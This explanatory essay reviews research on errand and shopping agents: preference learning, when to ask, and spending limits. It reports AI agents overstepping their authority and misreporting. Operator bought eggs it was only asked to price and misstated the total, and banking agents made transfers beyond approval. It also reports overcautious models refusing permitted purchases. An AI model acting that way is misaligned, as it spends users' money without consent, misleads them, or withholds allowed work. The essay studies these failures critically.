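| Choices that depended on the user's answer | 41.5% | 82.0% |
| Choices it could infer | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| Tasks fully successful | 39.2% | 53.8% |

Based on the published averages, the fall in precision amounts to roughly one unneeded request per task, compared with one in every six or seven tasks before. Most people would accept one pointless question to avoid getting the wrong dinner. But they might get tired of answering one on every errand, which the simulated user never did. The phase also did not change how well agents made the inferable choices, so an agent that misreads a user's habit will still misread it.

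For the dinner errand, a questioning phase also lets the robot ask its questions before the user's meetings. The agents in the test asked 2.3 times as many questions when a preferred item was unavailable, and the robot would discover this in the shop, while the user was in a meeting.

### When the user doesn't know either

So far the user has had the answers all along. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that shoppers often don't. Someone who has never bought hiking boots can't say how deep the tread should be, however politely the agent asks. People form many of their preferences while they shop, as they see what there is and learn what matters. The paper's model of such a shopper, CoPref, borrows a classification from economics:

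- search features, such as price or size, on which people can state a preference as soon as someone asks
- experience features, on which they need to see examples first
- credence features, such as the choice between two similar fabrics, on which they need an explanation

The simulated shopper starts with only a few preferences. It forms a preference about another feature when the agent does what that kind of feature requires. The same feature can be of a different kind for different people, since what is a technical detail to one person may be part of a hobby for another.

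Saracay and colleagues tested the idea with 25 people who imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, participants could answer a question directly or ask for examples or an explanation. None answered all ten questions directly. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. This evidence is modest because the purchase was imaginary and the study counted any written preference, whether or not the person would have been happy with the sweater.

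In CoShop, a benchmark built on the model, five agents helped simulated shoppers find clothes, films and books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had every preference at the start. When shoppers formed preferences along the way, it and the shopper together chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. No agent exceeded 56% in any category. The agents' models are no longer current, so how they failed matters more than their scores. The agents asked plenty of questions and showed some examples, but never volunteered an explanation of a technical feature. Access to the shopper's past ratings didn't help the two agents that had it, but fuller item descriptions raised one agent's accuracy from 36% to 46%.

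A robot at a fish counter has a camera and the food in front of it, so it could send the user a photo of the fish pie next to a side of salmon instead of asking what they would like. The caption could read, "Pie, $90, just needs heating. Salmon, $75, somebody has to cook it." The user could answer with one word during a meeting. The caption should include things the user may not have considered, such as who cooks, since agents in CoShop often wasted examples by repeating what the shopper had already told them. If the choice depended on specialist knowledge, the robot could add a line of explanation, for instance that monkfish stays firm in a stew while haddock falls apart.

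If people form preferences from what they see, the robot influences those preferences when it picks which photos to send. A user who hadn't thought of wine may choose it after seeing the $160 dinner with wine beside the $90 pie. It would be safer for the robot to send only options it would have been willing to buy without asking.

### Learning from corrections

A robot that runs errands for the same household every week has another source of information, which is what people say when it gets something wrong. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe an agent that keeps written notes on each user and revises them as it goes:

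1. Before acting, the agent searches its notes. If the request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, it asks the user and stores the answer.
2. It acts on the request, the notes and any answer.
3. If the user objects afterwards, a language model discards remarks with nothing to learn from, such as "Thank you", and condenses the rest into a short note. If an existing note is similar enough, the agent rewrites it. Otherwise it adds a new one.

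In one example, a user, Kate, tells the agent that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day it brings her a Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea at those times. Later it brings tea, but by then Kate has switched to coffee. The first correction adds a condition to a preference, and the second replaces a preference. If the agent had replaced "Coke" with "tea" after the first correction, it would have brought the wrong drink whenever Kate wasn't sleepy.

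Liang and colleagues tested this on a simulated household robot with 40 simulated users, and on a simulated shop with 20. The agents learned the users' preferences, then took a test without help. The researchers then changed the preferences and repeated both steps. On the household tasks, the full system scored 70.5% before the change and 68.8% after it. An agent that could ask beforehand but never received corrections fell from 54.1% to 35.7%, below the 44.8% of an agent with no notes. Once it had confident notes, it found nothing ambiguous and stopped asking, even though the notes were out of date.

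An agent that learned only from corrections did nearly as well as the full system, scoring 68.3% after the change, but it had to make mistakes first. Such mistakes are tolerable with soft drinks, but an errand robot would have to buy the wrong dinner or give away the wrong ladder to learn this way.

The paper includes a formula for why both kinds of feedback matter. Over T tasks, the expected number of mistakes grows no faster than in proportion to

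> K + γ × T × m⁻ᵏ

Here K is the number of times the user's preferences change, and γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that are ambiguous. The agent asks k questions on each ambiguous task, and each question divides the remaining possibilities evenly among m answers. For example, 30 of 100 errands might be ambiguous, with two changes of preference and three possible answers to each question. Ignoring constants, one question per ambiguous errand gives 2 + 10 = 12 mistakes, and two questions give about 5. More questions reduce the second term but not K, because a robot that is confident but wrong does not ask. Each change therefore leads to about one mistake, if the user corrects it immediately.

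Many users would eat a disappointing pie and say nothing, particularly in front of guests. If a robot counted silence as approval, it would buy the same pie again with more confidence each time, so it should treat silence as very weak evidence of approval.

The notes can also cover how the user likes to be asked. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four simulated users preferences about matters such as when an agent should act on its own. About a third of these preferences differed between work and private life. Agents with memory systems that search past conversations followed the preferences no better than agents with no memory.

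### Habits that have changed

It would be better for the robot to notice that a preference has changed before it acts on the old one. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six preferences before and after something they had planned to do. After 17.5% of these events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The researchers then generated months of conversation in which a simulated user mentions a life event but not the preference it changed. All 25 models tested leaned slightly towards the outdated preference, which made up 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors were evenly spread. Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations didn't help two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the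 change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points respectively.

A user who has given up dairy should tell the robot, rather than rely on it to infer this from a message about a doctor's appointment. After an obvious major change, such as a new baby, the robot can help by asking whether the user still wants the usual shopping.

A record of a user's old preference is still useful after the preference changes. Liang and colleagues' system overwrites old preferences, but *HabitusMem* (2026) keeps a retracted preference and marks it as no longer valid. An agent that has deleted the preference can't recognise it when it comes up again in different words. If the user no longer likes fish pie, a robot that kept the retracted preference could infer that the user probably won't want the fishmonger's "seafood bake" either.

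None of this should apply to the allergy. It is a hard constraint, meaning that no saving or convenience can outweigh it, and a year without any mention of nuts is not evidence that the allergy has gone away.

### Shared homes and private records

A household's history may also mix several people's habits. The usual $70 to $110 for a dinner with guests could come from one partner who spends $70 and another who spends $110, and the fish pie may be the favourite of someone who isn't eating tonight. In *AFA* (2026), two simulated residents took turns talking to the same device. When the system pooled their conversations, its answers drifted slightly towards the wrong person's profile, and keeping separate histories corrected this. Separate histories don't resolve disagreements between residents, however. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot that weighs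 arguments for each person's preference and selects one. On an errand, it seems reasonable to follow the tastes of the user who sent the robot and is paying, but the robot should apply everyone's allergies.

All these methods work better with more personal information, but people may not realise how much an agent has stored. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) reports that commercial agents store health and financial details, and that specific prompts recovered about 20% more information than users could see in the memory settings. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health information in about 180,000 real ChatGPT conversations, cites audits suggesting that most memory entries are added in the background without users noticing. An errand robot's record would also include facts about people who never agreed to be in it, such as the guest's allergy.

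Even if the robot hides its record of the user, its choices reveal some of what the record contains. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a business dealing with a personalised agent can infer private facts about the user, such as their diet from the restaurants the agent picks. A fishmonger who serves the same robot every week will learn a good deal about the family, though no more than from a regular human customer. A chain that serves thousands of robots could make such inferences systematically.

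*Personalize-then-Store* (2026) recommends letting users inspect, edit, correct and delete what an agent remembers. In the iPrefBench results, 50 relevant events were as useful as the whole diary, so a robot could further protect the user by keeping the full record at home and taking only the relevant part on each errand. At the counter, it can ask whether the pie contains nuts without mentioning who can't eat them.

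## When is a question worth the interruption?

When only the user knows something, such as whether tonight is a special occasion, the robot can ask, which takes some of the user's attention, or guess, which risks a mistake. According to decision theory, it should ask when the answer would, on average, prevent a loss greater than the burden of the interruption. Most of the evidence on how well machines make this choice comes from written tasks, simulated homes and simulated customers.

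### Hold back, ask or act

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out a decision rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in its best guess, whichever had the highest expected value.

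A robot at the fish counter has similar choices. Suppose the fishmonger suggests a $140 seafood dinner, which is more than the household usually spends. The robot estimates a 0.3 chance that the user would object. An unwanted purchase would cost the user $60 in overspending and annoyance, and a question would cost $3 worth of attention. (All these figures are invented.)

- Buying without asking costs 0.3 × $60 = $18 on average.
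- Asking first costs $3.

So the robot should ask. But if the shop takes meals back, a mistake might cost only $8, mostly for the return trip. Buying without asking then has an expected cost of 0.3 × $8 = $2.40, which is less than the cost of asking, so the robot should buy the dinner and report what it did.

The robot is 70% sure in both cases, so a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure" would treat them alike. For this reason, *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects to fixed confidence thresholds. The sensible threshold depends on the stakes. With $60 at risk, a question that costs $3 is worth asking if the chance of an objection is above 5%. With $8 at risk, the chance has to be above 37.5%.

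The robot could also buy the usual $90 fish pie. If the user would have welcomed the $140 dinner, they lose perhaps $10 of enjoyment, so the average loss is 0.7 × $10 = $7. Asking is still best, but it now saves only $4 instead of $15 because the robot has a decent alternative.

Horvitz showed that a choice among three options has two thresholds. Let p be the probability that the user would welcome the $140 dinner. The expected loss is 10 × p from buying the pie, 3 from asking, and 60 × (1 − p) from buying the dinner. The robot should buy the pie if p is below 0.3, ask if p is between 0.3 and 0.95, and buy the dinner if p is above 0.95. If the shop takes returns, the upper threshold falls to 0.625.

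This calculation leaves out the robot's authority to spend money. If the user had set a limit of $110, the robot could not buy the $140 dinner, whatever the value of p. It would have to buy the pie or ask the user.

### When the user can't answer until five

Suppose it is three o'clock and the user can't look at a phone for two hours. If the robot waits for an answer, there might be a 0.4 chance that nothing good is left or that it is too late to cook, and fixing that would cost the user $50. The expected cost of asking now is 0.4 × $50 + $3 = $23.

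| Average cost to the user | User can answer now | User can answer now, and the shop takes returns | No answer until five, no returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the usual pie | $7 | $7 | **$7** |
| Ask first | **$3** | $3 | $23 |
| Buy the $140 dinner | $18 | **$2.40** | $18 |

The robot should buy the pie. If it had considered only the $140 dinner and waiting, it would have bought the dinner, at $18 against $23 for waiting. Overreach can look reasonable when the user can't be reached, so the robot should look for a modest option before it decides that it has to do something bold. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when a system is unsure. For example, when LookOut couldn't tell which day an email meant, it showed the user the whole week.

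Often the user can be reached, but at a bad moment. Horvitz noted that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. If a phone buzzing during a meeting costs the user the equivalent of $10, buying the pie is better than asking. With these figures, and if the purchase can't be returned, a question that costs more than about $8.60 isn't worth asking, however unsure the robot is.

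Leaving the ladder in the garage until five, however, would do almost no harm, so the robot can save any question about it until then.

### Questions that change nothing

Dong and colleagues apply the rule to any question an agent might ask:

> net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − cost of asking

An answer is useful only if it could change what the robot does. If the robot will leave nuts out of the meal anyway, asking whether the guest with a nut allergy is coming won't change the menu.

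In one method, a language model estimates how likely each possible set of wants is. For each multiple-choice question it could ask, it re-estimates those probabilities under each possible answer and calculates how much better its choice would be. The agent asks the question whose benefit most exceeds the burden of asking, then repeats the process until no question is worth asking.

The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping with details removed from the request. Without tuning, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

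Like the assistance game, the method goes wrong when the robot's probabilities are wrong.

### Checking confidence against past cases

One way to deal with unreliable confidence is to compare it with situations where the right answer is known. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this with KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know". KnowNo uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction, which works as follows:

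1. The designers collect situations like those the robot will meet, each with a known right action. This is the calibration set.
2. For each situation, a language model writes several plausible actions, labels them A to E and chooses one. KnowNo records the probability that the model gives to each letter.
3. KnowNo sets a threshold that the right action's probability reaches in most of these situations, for example about 90% of them.
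4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.
5. If one option survives, the robot acts. If several survive, it asks.

Suppose the calibration set contains 19 errands and the target is 90%. The threshold is the second-lowest of the 19 probabilities that the model assigned to the right actions. When a new errand is added, the probability of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold in two of those places, or 10% of the time.

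If that threshold is 0.15, and the model gives 0.55 to the aluminium ladder and 0.38 to the wooden one, both score above it, so the robot asks which ladder is the neighbour's.

As Ren and colleagues describe it, the guarantee is that the surviving set includes the right option with the chosen probability. This probability is an average over many errands. If 80% of errands are clear and the robot always gets those right, it can get half of the unclear ones wrong and still reach 90%. The guarantee also doesn't account for stakes, so one of the errors could involve the nut allergy.

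The guarantee depends on new errands resembling the calibration set. A threshold calibrated on kitchen tasks has no guarantee in a fish shop, and it must be recalibrated if the language model changes. The method also can't keep the right action if the model never listed it.

Vague requests can also lead the robot to ask questions that have no value under the value-of-information rule. If the pie and a side of salmon would both be "nice", both may remain as options, and the robot asks the user to choose although either would do.

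### Do robots notice that something is missing?

Neither method helps if the robot's model doesn't register that a request is unclear. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, tested this with 1,000 pairs of written kitchen tasks. One task in each pair is clear, such as pouring coffee into a ceramic mug. The other leaves out a detail, so that it only mentions "a mug" when the kitchen has several. The unclear tasks fall into three groups:

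- preferences (42%), such as which mug to use, where the robot should always ask
- common sense (42.5%), such as what to toast bread in, where it should rarely need to
- safety (15.5%), such as which plate can go in the microwave, where a needless question is more forgivable

KnowNo and two related methods did badly, tending to ask about everything or nothing depending on the model. GPT models in particular gave their first choice such a high probability that no other option passed the threshold. Simply having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" captured the intended action more often in most comparisons. On KnowNo's own, simpler tasks, Ivanova and colleagues got a success rate of 79%, but the robot asked for help 80% of the time.

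The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scoring is also stricter than the stated aims. It counts any question about safety as a mistake, so I would not want it used to train an errand robot that has to decide whether to ask about nuts.

Sometimes the missing detail is already in the conversation. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) replaced clear names in household instructions with vague references, so that "the potato" became "the heated one". Its 2,700 instructions combined three levels of vagueness with three kinds of preceding conversation. Vague references lowered success rates in a simulated home by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points, mostly because the planner picked the wrong object or missed the right one.

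Jiang and colleagues found that the models could often work out what a request referred to when prompted to, but failed to do so while also writing a plan. Most of the models were small enough to run on a robot. Having the model restate the request in plain terms before planning raised one system's success by 6.5 points on average. An errand robot could do the same, turning "take the other one back too" into "return the wooden ladder next door" before deciding whether it needs to ask.

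Robots also need to compare a request with what they see. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), Wu, Zhou and colleagues showed 50 people videos of homes and had them write 500 questions for a robot. Of these questions, 32.4% lacked something needed for an answer. The researchers then built a test with 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer and the same number that it could answer.

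| Share of unanswerable questions declined | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit the description | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| The answer depends on taste | 15.1% | 75.2% |
| The question assumes something false | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| The robot would have to touch or open something | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The information isn't in view | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| All types | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the six models, but its two weakest categories are the ones that matter most for the dinner errand, which has two ladders and the word "nice".

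The obvious remedies had disappointing results. Prompting a smaller model to watch for unanswerable questions raised the share it declined from 29% to 76%, but also made it decline many more answerable ones. Training on examples raised the share to 83%, but the result was the same when the researchers swapped in random images. The model was relying on words such as "who", which often appear in unanswerable questions, instead of using the images. A robot trained this way might ask which ladder you mean when the garage has only one.

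The newest of these robot tests, *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. Its household robot receives a new instruction while doing another job. The robot can combine the jobs, do the new one later, switch to it at once, or ask. When the action or the place is unclear, it asks a question and offers a few possible answers.

In 120 written episodes, 21 of which called for a question, CIRRA chose the right reaction 74.2% of the time. The best of the methods that replanned the remaining work reached 44.2%. Most of CIRRA's 31 errors led to an unnecessary question, which is better than a wrong action on an errand. With a larger language model, CIRRA's score rose to 91.6%.

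Some of the required questions are dubious. The designers decided that words such as "out" never identify a place, so "The kitchen recycling goes out too" requires a question, even though a robot that had lived with the family for two weeks should know where the bins are. That rule accounts for nine of the 21 episodes.

Even a well-timed question doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. In *A Model-Agnostic Approach for Semantically Driven Disambiguation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Dogan, Patel and colleagues, 2024), ten people watched a video of a cluttered home and told a robot to fetch eight objects each. Only 29 of the 80 instructions gave the right room and location, and another 16 gave the wrong place.

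Their robot therefore asks about a property that the user is more likely to know than the object's location, such as whether a cup is full. It picks the property that should narrow down the location most. In the garage, the user might not remember which side the neighbour's ladder is on, but might remember that it has paint on it.

### A fixed budget of interruptions

A designer can limit the total number of questions instead of weighing each one separately. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) limited customer-service and shopping agents to one, two or three questions per task. Steps that a policy requires, such as proving identity or confirming a purchase, didn't count toward the limit. Once an agent reached its limit, it had to carry on without asking.

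They also measured how much each question demands of the user:

> attention cost = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

A language model scores each of the last two terms from 0 to 1. Avoidability is high if the user has already answered the question or the agent could look up the answer. A clear question about whether tonight is special might get a penalty of 1.2, while a muddled one about a price on the shop's chalkboard might get 2.3.

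This measure matches people's impressions fairly well. Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the higher-scoring conversation more tiring 75% of the time. Pointless questions were the main reason, and the length of the questions hardly mattered.

Without a budget, the agents asked 2.84 questions per task. The averages for eight models were:

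| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Task score kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | about 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column matters more than the task score, because agents that asked nothing still got most of that score. An agent limited to one question gets only half of the possible gain from asking.

Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. An adapted version of Dong and colleagues' rule didn't reduce it at all, and agents using the rule asked less valuable questions than agents without it under the same budget. The adapted rule estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs and compared that estimate with a threshold, so this result doesn't directly test the original rule. But it suggests that language models have difficulty estimating the value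 of their own questions.

A memory of the user's earlier answers helped more. Before each question, a second call to the model checked those answers and the agent's other findings, then approved, replaced or blocked the question. This check reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable ones.

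On shopping tasks, however, the check sometimes counted the options listed on a product page as things the user wanted. A robot could make the same mistake by treating the fish on the counter as evidence of what the user likes.

The right number of questions to allow depends on the model. On one set of tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model that asks good questions should be allowed more of them. With their illustrative penalty for taking up the user's attention, the three models that were best at asking did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

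An errand robot would need to change this scheme in two ways. It should save a question for the shop, since it can't know before leaving whether the pie has sold out. And when it has no questions left, "carry on without asking" should mean doing something the user has clearly allowed.

### Before departure, and when nobody replies

The least disruptive time to ask is before the robot leaves, while the user is still thinking about the errand. Grouping questions also reduces disruption. Suppose each interruption costs the user $2 and answering each question costs another $1. Three separate questions cost $9, but three in one message cost $5. The robot should ask a question worth only $1.50 if it is already sending a message, since adding the question costs $1 and asking it separately costs $3.

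A robot can put too many questions in one message. Zhang and colleagues count a message as one interruption no matter how many questions it contains, but score bundled questions as harder to read. For the dinner errand, the robot could ask, "Ordinary dinner or special occasion? Eating at seven? Is next door's ladder the wooden one?" The user can answer all three in a few words.

The robot needs a plan for when the user doesn't answer. How long LookOut waited depended on how likely the user was to want its help. If no answer came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. An errand robot can't abandon a dinner order partway through, but it can include its fallback in the question: "They have a $140 seafood dinner. I'll get the usual pie at 3:30 unless you'd prefer the seafood."

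The fallback has to be something the robot could have done without asking. "I'll buy the $140 dinner at 3:30 unless you object" looks just as polite, but the robot would be taking silence as consent. A user in a meeting would be silent whether or not they objected, so the chance that they object is still 0.3 and buying still costs $18 on average.

Replies can also arrive at an awkward time, for instance when the robot is halfway through a gate with a ladder. *CIRRA* labels each of a robot's skills as interruptible immediately, only at the next safe point, or not at all. In 125 trials, a humanoid robot using *CIRRA* always switched to the new instruction at the right moment, compared with about half the time for the best competing method. The trials didn't include unclear instructions, so they are evidence about handling replies, not about knowing when to ask. A robot carrying a ladder should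 put it down somewhere stable before acting on a change of plan.

### Should the robot ask by default?

The case for asking by default is that current agents mostly ask too little. The best agent in iPrefBench obtained fewer than half of the details that only the user knew. In Zhang and colleagues' shopping tasks, even agents with no limit on questions learned only 31% of the shopper's unstated requirements. A question is a minor interruption compared with giving away the wrong ladder, and the answer may be useful on later errands. Once the user has said which ladder belongs next door, the robot needn't ask again, so we undervalue the question if we count only its benefit to the current errand.

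People also expect some questions when they give instructions. Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which clarifications made up about 11% of exchanges about instructions, compared with 4% of spontaneous conversation.

But someone who has to answer ten questions about dinner might as well buy it themselves. Frequent questions can also stop working as a safeguard. OpenAI warns that people may approve everything without reading it, and this changes the calculation. Suppose the user approves half of the robot's requests without looking. Half of the objections then never reach the robot, and the $140 dinner costs 0.3 × 0.5 × $60 = $9 on average, before counting the interruption. That is already worse than buying the pie for $7 without asking.

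Current agents skip necessary questions and ask pointless ones, sometimes in the same task. Making them ask more questions or fewer overall reduces one problem but worsens the other.

Whether a robot should ask a question depends on the subject and the time. Before leaving, a robot that is new to a household should ask about anything that only the user knows and that would change what it does. It should ask less as it collects answers. It shouldn't ask about anything it can find out by looking, such as the price of the pie. When it is in the shop and the user is in a meeting, it should usually buy the modest option and save its one remaining question in case no modest option is acceptable.

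## How much may the robot spend without checking?

In February 2025, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent with its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, although Fowler had only wanted to know the price. He describes this in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025).

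To compare prices, Operator needed access to grocery delivery sites. Fowler logged it in without thinking about the credit cards those accounts held. It found a carton for $5.99 on one site, Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to see the final price, but Operator switched to Instacart, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, a credit card app reported this purchase:

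| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One dozen eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| **Total** | **$31.43** |

The extras came to $18.24, more than the eggs. Operator declined an Instacart membership but never asked Fowler to approve the purchase. It reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees. An agent with a $20 limit could have made the same purchase without detecting that it had exceeded the limit. Operator also didn't choose the cheapest eggs. Four of the Mercato cartons would have met the minimum for $23.96 before delivery.

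OpenAI had already trained Operator to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase or sending an email, as its *Operator System Card* (2025) described two weeks earlier. On 607 test tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. At that rate, an agent that took one such action a week would fail to ask about four times a year. OpenAI told the newspaper that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was working on stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. In May, OpenAI (2025) reported that a new version of Operator asked 94% of the time overall, and before every financial transaction in the test set.

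Asking for confirmation would have stopped the purchase, but Operator shouldn't have reached the checkout. Under the agency-law standard, an agent's belief about what it may do has to rest on something the user said or did. The user's request to "find" something didn't give Operator permission to buy it, and neither did the saved card that made payment possible.

Newer agents are much better at keeping to a stated budget. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, had 12 models buy data from simulated sellers. The models succeeded in 304 of the 324 runs that tested buying within a budget, and three of them (Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2) made no payment or budget errors on any of their 80 tasks. But agents still sometimes act without waiting for approval. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, Gemini took twelve financial actions without the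 required approval, Opus eleven and Sol eight. In one run, Gemini transferred $51,800 with approval for only $43,650, after reading that its request for a higher amount was still pending.

### Would people let an agent buy something they like?

The dinner request has no stated budget, so the robot has to judge how much it may spend without checking. Tests of shopping agents usually measure preference fit, or how well an item suits the user. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked whether an agent may buy a suitable item without checking. For example, an agent might find a discounted wide-toed trainer for someone who dislikes narrow shoes. The shoe could be exactly right, but the shopper may still want to see it before paying.

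They built their cases from real reviews of clothes and hotels. Each case started from a favourable version, in which the item suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled a concern the shopper had raised before, the price was normal, the shop accepted returns and there was plenty of stock. They then changed one factor at a time:

- **evidence:** reviews disagreed about the shopper's concern, or there was no information on it
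- **reversibility:** the sale was final
- **relative price:** the item cost between 12% and 90% of the shopper's stated ceiling or, in a later addition, 120% of it
- **urgency:** the item was likely to sell out

The product and the request stayed the same, so a change in an agent's behavior could be attributed to the factor that varied. A few other cases combined two factors, and one more made the item a poor match for the shopper's taste.

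Fifteen people played the shopper across 270 cases and gave 1,110 judgements. For each case, they chose the most they would let the agent do: not buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. Even in the favourable version, they withheld automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements, choosing confirmation in 33 and no purchase in four. Shimizu and colleagues also cite a survey of 25,590 people, in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an AI complete a purchase by itself.

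### What sixteen models did

The models received the same cases under five standing instructions. The most cautious was to ask "if there is any doubt", and the most permissive was "don't bother checking with me". For clothes, the models held back in these shares of cases:

| Factor | Most cautious instruction | Most permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing or conflicting | 100% | 60% |
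| Low stock and no evidence | 100% | 58% |
| Final sale | 92% | 17% |

Under the three more permissive instructions, the models bought the item 91% to 99% of the time, whether it cost 12% or 90% of the shopper's ceiling. At 120% of the ceiling, they bought it only 0.4% of the time. Even the models that had bought every time below the ceiling stopped buying above it.

Ignoring price below a stated ceiling isn't clearly a mistake. Someone who tells an agent it may spend up to $100 has little reason to complain if it spends $90, and the people in the study disagreed about price more than about most other factors. But a model that reacts mainly to an explicit ceiling has little to limit its spending when the user doesn't give one. The obvious remedy is for the robot to estimate a ceiling before it leaves home. Nobody has tested whether models stay within a ceiling they inferred as well as one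 they were given.

The results on weak evidence are more worrying. In 60% of the purchases that models made on weak evidence, the model had already labelled the evidence missing or conflicting. The models also bought 89% of the items that didn't suit the shopper's taste, though the case plainly described them as poor matches.

Under the most permissive instruction, the Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still held back from nearly all purchases on weak evidence, while the smallest GPT models almost never held back. But the careful models were often too cautious, holding back when people would have let them buy. The comparison is also a little harsh on permissive models, because people gave one judgement per case regardless of the model's standing instruction, and a model that buys after being told "don't bother checking with me" is partly doing as it was told.

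### A separate check on the evidence

Since a model may ignore its own doubts, Shimizu and colleagues gave the decision to a second, cheaper one:

1. The shopping agent proposes a purchase.
2. The checking model reads the shopper's concern and the product information, and nothing else.
3. If the information settles the concern, the purchase goes ahead. If not, the agent has to ask the user.

The check stopped every purchase that had weak evidence, across all sixteen models and all five instructions. Under the most permissive instruction, it produced 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if every purchase were confirmed. It required needless confirmation for only 2% of purchases with good evidence. Relying on the agent's own reading of the evidence would have caught only 60% of the purchases with weak evidence.

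These figures probably overstate how well the check works, because the researchers had either included the relevant evidence or removed it, and real product pages are less clear-cut. The check also doesn't account for price or returns, so it would approve a $160 dinner as readily as a $90 one if the ingredients were clear.

A robot would have to change the third step. If nobody has said whether the fish pie contains nuts, the robot should ask the fishmonger, because the user doesn't know what went into it. If the answer is unclear, the robot should buy something else.

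### How well can a robot learn one person's limits?

The fifteen people often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement reflected consistent personal preferences. One person might allow any purchase they could return, while another wanted to check every final sale. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's judgements predicted whether that person would allow other automatic purchases with a median accuracy of 0.79, ranging from 0.61 to 0.93 across individuals.

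That is useful but less impressive than it sounds, since always guessing a person's more common answer was right 68% of the time on average. The method still beat changing the agent's settings, which averaged only 72% accuracy even when the researchers picked the best of 80 combinations of model and instruction for each person. A more permissive instruction makes an agent buy more of everything, including things a particular person would want to check first.

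What the model learned about clothes didn't help with hotels. When the researchers trained it on one and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from between 0.83 and 0.91 to about 0.32, roughly what guessing among the three answers would give. This result comes from one person, a member of the research team, so it is weak evidence about people in general. The whole group also treated the two differently, allowing automatic purchase in 50% of judgements about hotels and 25% of those about clothes. A robot that has learned when its user will let it buy one kind of thing without checking should therefore assume very little about other kinds.

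At one errand a week, the robot would need seven to nine months to collect 30 to 40 judgements. It could instead ask the user to judge a set of imaginary purchases on the first day, though people may answer differently when the money is real.

Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's judgements into a short written policy, with lines such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and gave it to the models. Without the policy, models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where that person hadn't allowed it, depending on the model. Every model did this less often with the policy, and the range fell to 11% to 48%. But the models also missed 36% of the purchases that the person would have allowed, up from 15%. The researchers wrote each policy from the same cases they used for the test, so the results show how well models follow a policy, but not how well the policy would handle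 new purchases.

The whole study has similar limits. The shoppers were people from the researchers' network who played roles and spent no money. Two of them were authors and supplied 30% of the judgements, although leaving them out barely changed the results. Nobody judged the same case twice, so some apparent differences between people may just be indecision. The researchers also made up the prices, return policies and stock levels. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a real agent would overspend. The differences between factors are more believable, because each comes from changing one detail of the same case.

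### "No more than", "about" and "between"

Users who do mention money usually do so in one of three ways. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ComboShoppingBench*, tested all three with 291 requests for baskets of goods, such as a group meal or the parts for a computer. In each case, the budget applied to the final payment, after coupons and including delivery fees. For the dinner, the three forms might be:

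| Form | Example | What it allows | How often agents complied |
|---|---|---|---|
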